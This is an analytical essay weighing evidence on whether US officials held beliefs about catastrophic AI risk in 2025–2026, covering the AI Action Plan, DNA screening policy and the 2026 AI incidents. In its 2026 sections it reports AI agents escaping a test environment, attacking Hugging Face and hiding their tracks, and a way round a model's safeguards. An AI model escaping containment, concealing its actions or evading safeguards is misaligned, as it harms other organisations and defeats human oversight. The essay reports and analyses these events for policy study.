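The National Interest (2026) judged the 2026 assessment "sharper and more strategically sound" than the intelligence analysis in the administration's strategy documents, which suggests that the pressure has limits and that the analysts didn't just repeat the White House's views.

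An omission is therefore much weaker evidence than a mention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts who take loss of control seriously would still leave it out of an assessment 80% of the time, because the document mainly covers the next year and their bosses prefer other subjects. Analysts who think it fanciful would leave it out 95% of the time. An outsider who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the analysts take it seriously should drop only to 46% after an edition that omits it, but rise to 80% after one that includes it. On these numbers, the outsider can infer a good deal about what the analysts believed from the March 2026 sentence, but almost nothing from the omission in 2025.

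### The RAND assessment

The United States has also made one official attempt to assess catastrophic risks specifically. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats that could set back or end civilization. The department had to include separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences wherever experts could credibly give them. Outsiders would need those estimates to tell whether officials thought a risk was low or gave it low priority.

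RAND, a research organization that often works for the government, wrote the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* and published it in October 2024. It covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Scientists can use craters and ash layers to estimate how often large asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, but AI has no such record, and RAND gave no comparable probability for it. RAND treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, more likely. It also considered whether people might lose power to AI systems.

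The assessment came out a few days before Trump won the election, so it records what experts were telling the government just before the change in tone. The law requires a new edition only every ten years, so there will be no Trump-era version to compare it with unless the department publishes one sooner.

### The reports ordered in autumn 2026

After a summer of AI security incidents, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October 2026. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, leads it and that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The White House has also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors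 on Science and Technology. Neither report seems to have appeared by early November.

The Force could cover "risks and opportunities" without estimating how likely anything is. It could simply list dangers next to benefits, and A and B could both sign that list. Telling A and B apart would require a probability for a stated harm over a stated period, given separately for misuse and loss of control.

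These reports will also be closer to politics than the threat assessments are. Vance sits on the Force, and Sacks and Kratsios co-chair the council, so three of the officials whose beliefs are in question will have a say in the findings. That makes the reports weaker as independent estimates of the danger but more useful as evidence of what those officials are willing to endorse.

The scientists who test the models may also have less distance from the White House. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

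If either report contains a probability, it will be an estimate made after the events of 2026, so it may not show what officials believed in 2025. Vance might, for example, sign a report in February that puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 5%. He could have already believed that when he spoke in Paris, or he could have put the chance at 0.1% then and raised it after AI agents carried out attacks in the summer of 2026.

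## What do the safety provisions kept in the AI Action Plan show?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes precautions against AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks, and whoever wrote them presumably thought such attacks possible. But the administration gave up very little by adopting the precautions, and most would be worth having for other reasons, so they are weak evidence of how likely senior officials thought a catastrophe was. They are even weaker evidence of what officials thought about loss of control, which the plan never mentions by name.

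### Four precautions

Most of the actions the White House recommended in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) concern topics such as data centers, exports and job training. Four groups of actions relate to catastrophic risk.

| Precaution | Harm it addresses | Whom it binds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Someone uses AI to help make a pathogen | Institutions with federal research funding and, through them, their suppliers | Slower and more expensive orders, plus enforcement |
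| Tests of frontier models | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | No company; CAISI tests models with the developers' cooperation | The testers' time |
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | AI that behaves unpredictably when lives depend on it | Nobody | Research money |
| Incident response | AI failures that disrupt vital services | Federal agencies | New manuals, training and equipment |

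A biologist can order a gene online. She sends a company the DNA sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. A company that screens its orders compares the string with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why she wants the DNA. Gammack warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that AI could redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles a known threat but is still dangerous.

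Under the plan, institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen, and the government would enforce this instead of taking their word for it. The plan also recommends that suppliers share data about suspicious customers. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that an attacker can split a dangerous sequence into pieces, order each from a different company and assemble them, so that no single supplier would see enough to be alarmed.

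Of the four provisions, only the screening clause would impose a requirement on anyone outside the government. CAISI would evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, and nothing in the plan would stop a company from refusing. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, accordingly classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government.

The research program has three parts. In interpretability, researchers study what happens inside a model and why it gave a particular answer. In robustness, they try to make models resist inputs designed to trick them. In AI control, they look for ways to use a model safely even if it might be working against the people who run it, for example by having a second model check its work. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead the program.

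The incident response provision is the most ordinary of the four. Agencies would add AI to the playbooks they already use for cyberattacks, and response teams would get "fly-away kits", the equipment they take to an emergency.

### Does the plan mention loss of control?

The plan doesn't contain the phrase "loss of control" or the words "catastrophic" or "existential". Its provision for AI control research comes closest to the subject, since someone worried about a model that hides its intentions would want that research. But the plan gives a different reason for it, which is that today's models are hard to use in defense and other areas "where lives are at stake" because nobody can fully predict how they will behave. A general who had never heard of loss-of-control risk could want the same research because he needs a targeting system that works consistently.

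The plan's introduction also mentions the need to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". This could include loss of control, but it could equally include a new kind of bank fraud. The incident response section covers failures of AI systems. A system that copies itself to avoid being shut down has failed in some sense, but a cybersecurity playbook is better suited to a breakdown or a hacked model.

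The AI Action Plan is much more direct about misuse than about loss of control. It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" and lists the weapons they might help people build. The word "may" doesn't give a probability, but the plan names the harm and says it could come soon, and it does neither for loss of control.

### How Dean Ball wrote the plan

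Dean Ball, a policy analyst, was a senior adviser in Kratsios's office until August 2025. A few weeks after leaving, he described his work at length in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works. Ball "held the pen" on the plan for most of the process. When two agencies wanted conflicting wording, he decided between them.

He wrote more of the plan than one person usually writes of a government strategy. The draft was about 75% similar to the final version by late April, three months before publication. He had done most of his research for it before he joined the White House, so some of its ideas date from his time as an outside analyst.

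Ball sent each agency only the passages of the draft that concerned it. The usual procedure was to send every agency the whole draft and negotiate, but he thought this would cause leaks and delays, and invite comments from career staff on subjects that weren't theirs. If the Energy Department appeared in one of five recommendations under a heading, it got all five and the paragraph above them. He estimated that this meant 20 to 40 separate negotiations. He also used AI to simulate the agencies' objections so he could prepare for them.

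White House offices received the full text about a month before publication and could comment on any of it. The agencies saw the full text only at the last minute, and Ball asked them to approve only their own parts.

Ball described the plan as a "should" document with no "shalls", meaning it recommends actions but doesn't order them. He chose actions that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets.

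This is Ball's own account of his importance, and he had reason to overstate it. He later fell out with some of the administration. In July 2026, after Ball had joined OpenAI, Sacks questioned whether Ball's views on Chinese AI models amounted to regulatory capture on behalf of his new employer. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* reported these attacks, which were about Ball's judgment and motives. The article doesn't report either man denying that Ball drafted the plan, and it still calls him one of its architects.

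The quarrel shows that treating Ball's views as the administration's is risky. Sacks signed a plan that Ball had drafted, and a year later he was publicly suspicious of Ball's ideas about regulation.

### Whose belief does a clause record?

The clause on AI control research could reflect the beliefs of at least four different groups of people.

Ball wrote the clause, or at least decided to keep it. He knew about loss of control, and said in the interview that much of what worries people in AI safety comes down to values, alignment and "maintaining human control over these things". The clause is good evidence that he thought the research was worthwhile.

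The agencies' approval of the program is weaker evidence that officials believed in catastrophic risk. DARPA could agree to run it because the agency likes difficult research and the project would suit its staff. Ball didn't ask DARPA's director how likely he thought an AI system was to escape human control.

The White House offices that read the whole plan could have objected to the clause, and evidently none did so strongly enough to get it removed. But it was one of more than 90 recommendations, and officials with limited time and goodwill will fight over the ones that bother them, which are unlikely to include research that doesn't slow anyone down.

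Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, signed the introduction, which shows that they were willing to defend the plan as a whole. Sacks's essay against rapid take-off appeared only weeks later, so he clearly saw no conflict between signing a plan that included research on AI control and dismissing a well-known route to losing control.

Trump's own view is the hardest to determine. Ball said that the president's objective for the plan was American AI dominance, "Period." He also said that interviewers for administration jobs wanted to know whether candidates could predict Trump's position on an issue, even one the president had probably never discussed. Staff chosen for that skill will write what they think the president would approve. The clauses on bioweapons and AI control therefore suggest that Ball didn't expect Trump to object to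 them, but they don't show that Trump feared either danger.

### From a kept clause to a belief

Someone who sees the safety provisions as proof that officials still believed in catastrophic AI risk has to make an argument like this:

1. The provision protects against a catastrophic AI risk.
2. The officials in question knew about it and could have removed it.
3. Keeping it cost them something.
4. All they got in return was a lower chance of catastrophe.
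5. They must therefore have thought the catastrophe likely enough to justify the cost.

Even if all of this is true, it only shows what officials believed in July 2025. To say they "retained" a belief in catastrophic risk, we'd also have to know that they held it earlier, and the earlier statements of Trump, Vance, Sacks and Kratsios don't establish that.

DNA screening guards against a catastrophe, since an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. But it works against any attacker who needs to order DNA, whether or not he used a chatbot, so an official who thinks AI adds nothing to the danger could still support it out of fear of terrorists trained in biology.

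It is more doubtful that officials chose to keep the provisions, because the government had been working on some of them for years. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), officials first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. They finalized a new version in 2023, and Biden's AI order made screening a condition of federal funding. In April 2024, OSTP, the White House science office that Kratsios now runs, published the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research, in which he directed the same office to revise or replace this framework. Hopkins notes that the Action Plan's screening clause mirrors that order. So when Ball's plan appeared in July, it recommended something the president had already ordered and several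 earlier administrations had worked on.

The administration probably didn't keep the safety provisions just because nobody got around to removing them, since it searched the policies it inherited for things to remove. The plan tells the Commerce Department to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a guide to managing AI risks, and it attacks Biden's AI order twice. Officials who read that closely would probably have noticed a rule they considered pointless. The May order also went further than Biden's framework by adding enforcement, which takes a deliberate decision.

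Political bargaining explains more of why the plan kept these provisions. Ball advised people with policy ideas to look for proposals that would get "different people rowing in the same direction", even in odd combinations. DNA screening is a good example. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes its momentum to support from both parties on national security grounds, industry support for binding rules and a series of biosecurity incidents. Hopkins's own center at Johns Hopkins University had recommended the screening clause to the White House.

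People could support the DNA screening clause for different reasons. One might fear an AI-designed pandemic. Another might believe covid came from a laboratory and want tighter rules for biologists. Someone at a DNA company might want to stop losing orders to competitors who don't screen, and a White House aide might want the plan to look responsible. Only the first has to think that AI makes a catastrophe much more likely.

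Officials could also have different reasons to support the plan's tests of frontier models. The White House reasoned that because American models are ahead, the risks they pose are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. An official who cares only about the race would want that preview. CAISI would also examine Chinese models for hidden vulnerabilities and Communist Party talking points. The results would help someone sell American AI abroad, even if he sees no chance of an AI-assisted plague.

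The clearest weakness in the argument is that none of these four precautions would require an American AI company to delay a model, submit to a test or change a product. The administration was willing to put conditions on AI companies for other reasons. Under the same plan, the government would buy large language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". The administration could have used the same purchasing power, without asking Congress, to require those developers to let CAISI test whether their models could help with bioweapons, but it didn't.

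This comparison is some evidence of the administration's priorities. It was willing to put pressure on AI companies over political bias, but the plan didn't propose doing so over pathogens. An official who thought the bioweapons risk was high might still have been satisfied with voluntary testing, since the leading companies were already cooperating. But someone who read only the plan would find it hard to believe that the administration considered an AI-assisted pandemic one of its most urgent problems.

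The remaining explanation is selective belief, meaning that officials believed in the danger of misuse but not in loss of control. This fits the text well, since the AI Action Plan names misuse and recommends action against it, but mentions loss of control only indirectly, if at all. But the same text could come from officials who took both dangers equally seriously. The government already had agencies for pathogens and cyberattacks, whose staff could approve a paragraph about their own work. Ball had nobody to send a paragraph about AI systems that escape their developers, because no agency was responsible for them.

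### What would a costly signal look like?

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief because someone without that belief would not have accepted the burden of doing it. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. Even if a degree teaches nothing that an employer needs, it can still show that a graduate is able, as long as less able people would find it so hard to get that they wouldn't bother. If everyone could get a degree easily, it would be useless as a signal.

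For officials, the signal has to be expensive enough to put off those who think the risk is negligible, but not so expensive that it also puts off those who take it seriously. Side benefits make it less informative. In the decision rule used for Officials A and B, an official adopts a measure if p × r × L is greater than C. If the measure also gives him a side benefit S, such as praise from industry, he adopts it whenever

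p > (C − S) / (r × L)

In the earlier invented example, r is 10%, L is 1,000 and C is 1. With no side benefit, an official adopts the measure only if he puts the chance of catastrophe above 1%. If the side benefit, S, is 0.9, that threshold falls to 0.1%. If S is 1.2, even an official who thinks catastrophe is impossible adopts the measure, so an outsider can't infer anything about his estimate from the decision.

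The burden also has to fall on the person sending the signal. A rule that is very hard on university biologists doesn't necessarily hurt the White House, and an administration already fighting with universities might even welcome it.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways governments can make their commitments credible: they can spend resources up front, as when they mobilize an army, or commit themselves publicly so that backing down later would hurt them. The Action Plan did little of either for its safety provisions. It relied on existing budgets and contained no instruction that anyone "shall" act. Trump, Vance and five cabinet secretaries put their reputations behind the plan when they announced it, but they had promised to win the AI race, so failing to follow through on DNA screening would have caused them little embarrassment.

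What officials did after publication is therefore more informative than the text.

### The deadline for DNA screening

Trump's order of 5 May 2025 gave Kratsios's office 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the framework for DNA screening. The deadline should have made this provision more likely than most to be carried out. Ball told Statecraft that the provisions of executive orders that get implemented are the ones with deadlines.

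No new framework had appeared by the end of August. The following June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) sent the White House a letter noting that more than 400 days had passed since the order and asking whether the framework existed. Legis1 reported in July that Congress's researchers couldn't find out either. In early September, a government web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still said an update was coming.

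The White House issued the policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after Trump ordered it.

The delay is weak evidence that officials didn't expect an AI-assisted pandemic within a few years, because the administration was also late with a policy on a subject it cared about a great deal. Trump's order called for a policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, within 120 days, by the beginning of September 2025. Trump has long blamed covid on a laboratory in Wuhan, and the order was mainly about such research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the final version is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

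The administration missed its DNA screening deadline by most of a year, even though it talked constantly about the biological danger. This delay was several months longer, but it can't be very good evidence that officials thought the danger was small.

A staff shortage is a plausible reason for both delays. When Ball left, Kratsios's office had 25 or 30 staff, and former employees had told him that it had about 150 under Biden. Ball thought the smaller office had achieved considerably more, and he joked that ten-person biosecurity and biotechnology teams would spend most of their time fighting over what counted as biosecurity. But he also said that implementing the plan would be harder than writing it, and that the office would have to hire. A small team can write a strategy quickly if one person is in charge of the draft, but a policy on DNA screening needs technical standards, penalties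 and the agreement of every agency that funds biology research.

An invented example shows how much the staff shortage matters. An outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the officials responsible took engineered pandemics seriously. Indifferent officials would miss the deadline by a year 80% of the time. If serious officials with plenty of staff would be that late only 10% of the time, the delay should lower his estimate to 11%. If the office is so short-staffed that even serious officials would be that late 60% of the time, his estimate should fall only to 43%.

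It is harder to blame a lack of staff for the decision not to leave the 2024 framework fully in force until its replacement was ready, because leaving it in place would have taken hardly any work. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes Trump's order as countermanding the existing requirements and leaving the future of screening uncertain. Someone who was very worried about mail-order pathogens would have wanted the old rule to stay in place for those 18 months, even if he thought it was too weak. But he might have expected the gap to last only the 90 days set out in the order, and the order came from an administration that disliked keeping Biden's policies.

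### What the new policy costs, and whom

The new policy is stricter than the one it replaced. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to NTI, these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the DNA string) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, must refuse a job unless verified software has authorized it.

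Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Officials probably wouldn't have designed these penalties if they thought the threat of engineered pathogens was imaginary.

But universities and suppliers bear most of the cost, and many suppliers want the rules. Gammack, who works for one, writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away. A company that skips screening can win those orders, so the companies that screen want the government to require it of everyone. In the formula, S is large for officials who bring in such a rule. Biologists may complain, but they have little influence over an administration that has just banned some of their experiments.

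The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, although a terrorist is unlikely to seek federal funding. This gap is better explained by limited authority than by a lack of concern, because the White House can attach conditions to its own grants but needs Congress to regulate everyone else. Bills in both chambers would do that. Pushing hard for one of them would use up influence that the administration could have used on something else, so it would be stronger evidence of concern than the policy itself.

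王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays a Science report in which biologists point out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, not to those laboratories already own. Esvelt still welcomed the policy, and Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

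Endy also questioned whether the standards institute would get the money for all its new duties. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding", so officials can order the work without paying for it. If the money doesn't come, the software will go unverified, and outsiders will again have to judge whether the government didn't care about the work or wasn't able to do it.

By November 2026 officials had also seen the Mythos model and a summer of attacks by AI agents, so the policy's strictness is poor evidence of what they thought when they published the Action Plan.

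### Ten million dollars a year

Under the plan, CAISI is supposed to test American models for dangerous capabilities, test Chinese ones for backdoors and propaganda, help write security standards for data centers, advise on incident response, work with DARPA on AI control, run meetings for other agencies and recruit leading researchers. It has had only about $10 million a year for all this work.

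CAISI's small budget is poor evidence that anyone lowered their estimate of the risk. It would be a strange choice for a government that considered AI-assisted bioweapons a pressing threat and had chosen CAISI as its main defense, but Congress controls the money, and the center was never large under Biden either. The national laboratories and intelligence agencies can also do some of the most sensitive testing with funds that don't appear in CAISI's budget.

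CAISI used its funding to complete more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, so the testing promised in the plan did take place. The total doesn't show how many of these were serious attempts to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because a week of questions about cybersecurity and several months of work with virologists would each count as one evaluation.

The center has also had a succession of directors. This turnover could mean that senior officials neglected the center because they thought it unimportant, but it could equally mean that people fought for control of it because they thought it mattered. Either way, the turnover makes the testing worse, because directors set the testing agenda, hire the scientists and persuade companies to share models before release, and each new one has to start some of that again.

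CAISI has also stopped publishing reports. This could be a sign that officials lost interest, because publishing results is one of the easiest ways to show that a testing center is working. But a government that took the danger very seriously might also stop publishing. A detailed report on how a model helped a tester grow a virus would be useful to people who want to cause harm, and companies are more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they know its weaknesses won't be made public.

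To find out whether officials stopped believing in catastrophic AI risk or ranked it lower, members of Congress with security clearances could ask to see the unpublished results. They could also ask who in the White House had read them and what that person did next.

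## What do the policy changes of 2026 reveal about beliefs in 2025?

Trump, Vance, Lutnick and Kratsios were all still in office in 2026, when they got strong new reasons to worry about AI. In April they learned that one model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and the administration responded with measures against cyberattacks. Over the summer, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' systems. Trump then called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, while his staff got companies to promise better control of their models. This pattern fits selective belief better than a general change of mind, but it is much better evidence of what officials thought in 2026 than of what they thought in 2025.

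### What Mythos showed

In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. These are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses them. Companies can use a list of such flaws to repair their software, but criminals can use it to break in. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected partners, so that they could secure the most important software.

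Officials learned from Mythos that misuse had become easier, but they learned little about loss of control, because its users had asked it to find flaws. In an April call, Vance warned company chiefs about attacks on small-town banks and water plants, but such attacks would not be catastrophic unless vital systems collapsed on a large scale. An official could therefore be alarmed by Mythos and still think an AI catastrophe unlikely.

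### From drug approval to a voluntary review

The White House asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more companies, Mint reports. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, went much further on 6 May, telling Fox Business that developers should release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Goldman quotes him. Biden's order had required companies to report their test results but not to wait for approval. Hassett's idea was closer to the testing agency that Sacks had argued against on his podcast in 2023.

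Someone who wants proof of safety before release presumably thinks an unsafe model could do serious harm. But Hassett was talking about an order the administration was still studying, and his colleagues didn't take up the comparison. The same day, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote on X that the administration would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

Sacks, who had left his post as czar but still advised the White House, was calmer. "People are treating this like some existential threat," he said on *All-In*. He didn't think it was one, as long as everyone used the new tools to strengthen their defenses. That condition means he saw a danger that people had to deal with. A threat can also be catastrophic without being existential. Humanity would survive an attack that cut off electricity to half the country for a month, but it would still be a catastrophe. Mythos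 doesn't seem to have changed Sacks's mind about the larger danger he had dismissed in August 2025.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he called it off when some of the invited executives were already on their way. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". His main reason, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), was that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody," and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

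Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made government review mandatory. The draft that Trump rejected made review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. The signed order keeps review voluntary but cuts the limit to 30 days, and it rules out using the arrangement as authority for compulsory licensing. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that many AI companies had wanted a shorter review.

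Officials A and B could both have cut the review from 90 days to 30, so the cut doesn't show how little Trump feared the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 30-day review removes 6% of the risk and another 60 days removes 4% more, because testers find the worst problems first. A still puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4%, B puts it at 2%, and L is 1,000 for both. B thinks each day of delay helps China, so he counts three times as much harm from delay as A does.

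| Official | Benefit of first 30 days | Cost | Benefit of 60 more days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A and B would both sign the 30-day order and refuse the longer one. Trump's explanation sounds like B's, since he talked about the lead over China and didn't dispute the danger. But A could have given the same explanation, and it would have pleased the companies.

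The officials who wrote the order had one kind of misuse in mind, the hacking that Mythos had just demonstrated. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that agencies must build a classified test of cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that could coach a novice through growing a virus, but was mediocre at hacking, would fall outside the review, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements with companies.

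The administration's language changed less than its policy. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that the administration had started out against guardrails and now had no better word than "guardrails" for what it wanted to do. This is one anonymous person's impression, but it is a good reason not to treat the old slogans as the administration's current estimate of the risk.

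### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of 12 June that it needed a license to let any foreign national use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone.

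Of everything the administration did in 2026, taking a leading American developer's best models off the market comes closest to showing sincere concern, because it risked a setback in a race the administration was determined to win. A year earlier, Lutnick had complained that people used national security as a cover for regulation.

But some officials may also have welcomed the letter because it made trouble for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted after a dispute over military use of its models. However, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The administration had no such feud with OpenAI, so a desire to keep a powerful hacking tool out of foreign hands explains both actions better than a grudge does.

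Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Gold reports that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the method simple and said other companies' models had the same weakness. Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days and said the work with Anthropic would strengthen American leadership in AI. The episode is good evidence that by June 2026 he was willing to make sacrifices, at least briefly, to prevent cyber misuse, but it isn't evidence that he feared AI systems acting on their own.

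### A hoax and an accord

In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that investigators found nearly 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks. People had set the goal of the test, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company. This was a real but small loss of control, very far from a catastrophe. Other AI companies later disclosed escapes of their own.

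The summer's events should have made officials take loss of control more seriously if they had doubted it only because it had never happened outside a laboratory. But in mid-September Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put Trump on speakerphone at the All-In Summit, a conference run by Sacks's podcast. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." He also said that "we have to be careful", but not to the point of stopping an industry.

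Unlike most of what officials said in 2025, this is a claim about how likely a harm is. Trump was talking to technology investors who wanted light regulation, so he had a reason to reassure them. But the midterm elections were about seven weeks away, and a University of Massachusetts poll found that 57% of Americans thought he had handled AI poorly, while 23% thought he had handled it well. A politician thinking only of votes would probably have avoided the word "hoax". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump kept using it and blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, so he may well have meant it.

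Vance, by contrast, called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" that month. He was questioning their motives, which leaves open whether the danger is real. He had made much the same accusation in 2024, when he was a senator, and again in Paris, so neither Mythos nor the escaped agents had changed his mind about the companies.

In late September, Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House to sign an accord. They promised to work with independent auditors who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intend, and to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

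On 3 December officials met the companies again to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to announce how it would "monitor the alignment of models", meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend. By the end of January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

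A president who considered the whole subject a hoax could still have a use for alignment monitoring, because its stated purpose is to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Someone can consider an AI takeover impossible and still want OpenAI's agents to stay out of other companies' servers. The accord also required very little of the administration, since the companies do the work and had agreed to do it. Its terms are evidence that officials took escaped agents seriously, but only weak evidence that they expected anything worse.

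### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump set up a task force named after his new term for AI. Its chair, Jay Clayton, described its purpose in terms of the AI race. "The risk of not being first is high," he said (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He argued that being first would make the other risks easier to address. On this view, slowing down makes AI more dangerous, so even a high estimate of the risk is a reason to go faster.

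RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force, at its first meeting, asked the president's science council to examine three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last could include a catastrophic loss of control, but it could also mean deciding which company is liable when an AI agent causes damage.

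Clayton seemed to have the second meaning in mind. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He was considering mandatory incident reporting and gave the example of a test in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. A regulator would talk this way about a car with faulty brakes. Clayton needed to believe only that companies should fix defective products and warn the government about them, not that agents could one day seize power.

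In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose founding memorandum concerns misuse by foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's six tasks, which are mostly about coordinating investigations and prosecutions. The department did not mention AI systems acting alone, but prosecutors need a defendant, so one would expect this omission whatever they believed.

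The Super Intelligence Force met again that month to discuss AI-powered attacks, including attacks by autonomous agents. Its members wanted banks, energy companies and emergency services to report such attacks without fear of being sued. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and the Force's vice chair, described progress on standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The Force announced no mandatory rules.

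Officials' words and actions moved in the same direction on cyber misuse but diverged on loss of control. Trump publicly dismissed the extreme version of loss of control while his appointees worked on the small version that had already happened. These positions are consistent if officials see escaped agents as software faults, but hard to reconcile if more capable agents could do the same thing on a much larger scale, which is what the people Trump accused of a hoax are worried about.

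### Did the talks with China lower the race cost?

The clearest way to tell Official A from Official B was to remove the prospect of losing ground to China, which only B considers. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn of 2026 and discussed AI both times, so this test may seem to have taken place.

In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. Analysts said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that AI was a shared risk for the two countries but that competition still loomed. In November, in Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement on television, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement.

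Neither agreement requires Chinese companies to test models, report incidents or delay releases. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The race continued as before, so the talks can't serve as the test.

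In the invented example, B originally put the benefit of the reporting duty at 2 and its harm at 3, of which 2 came from the race. If talks with China reduced the harm from the race by a tenth, the total harm would fall to 2.8 and he would still say no. The talks would have to cut the harm from the race by more than half to change his decision.

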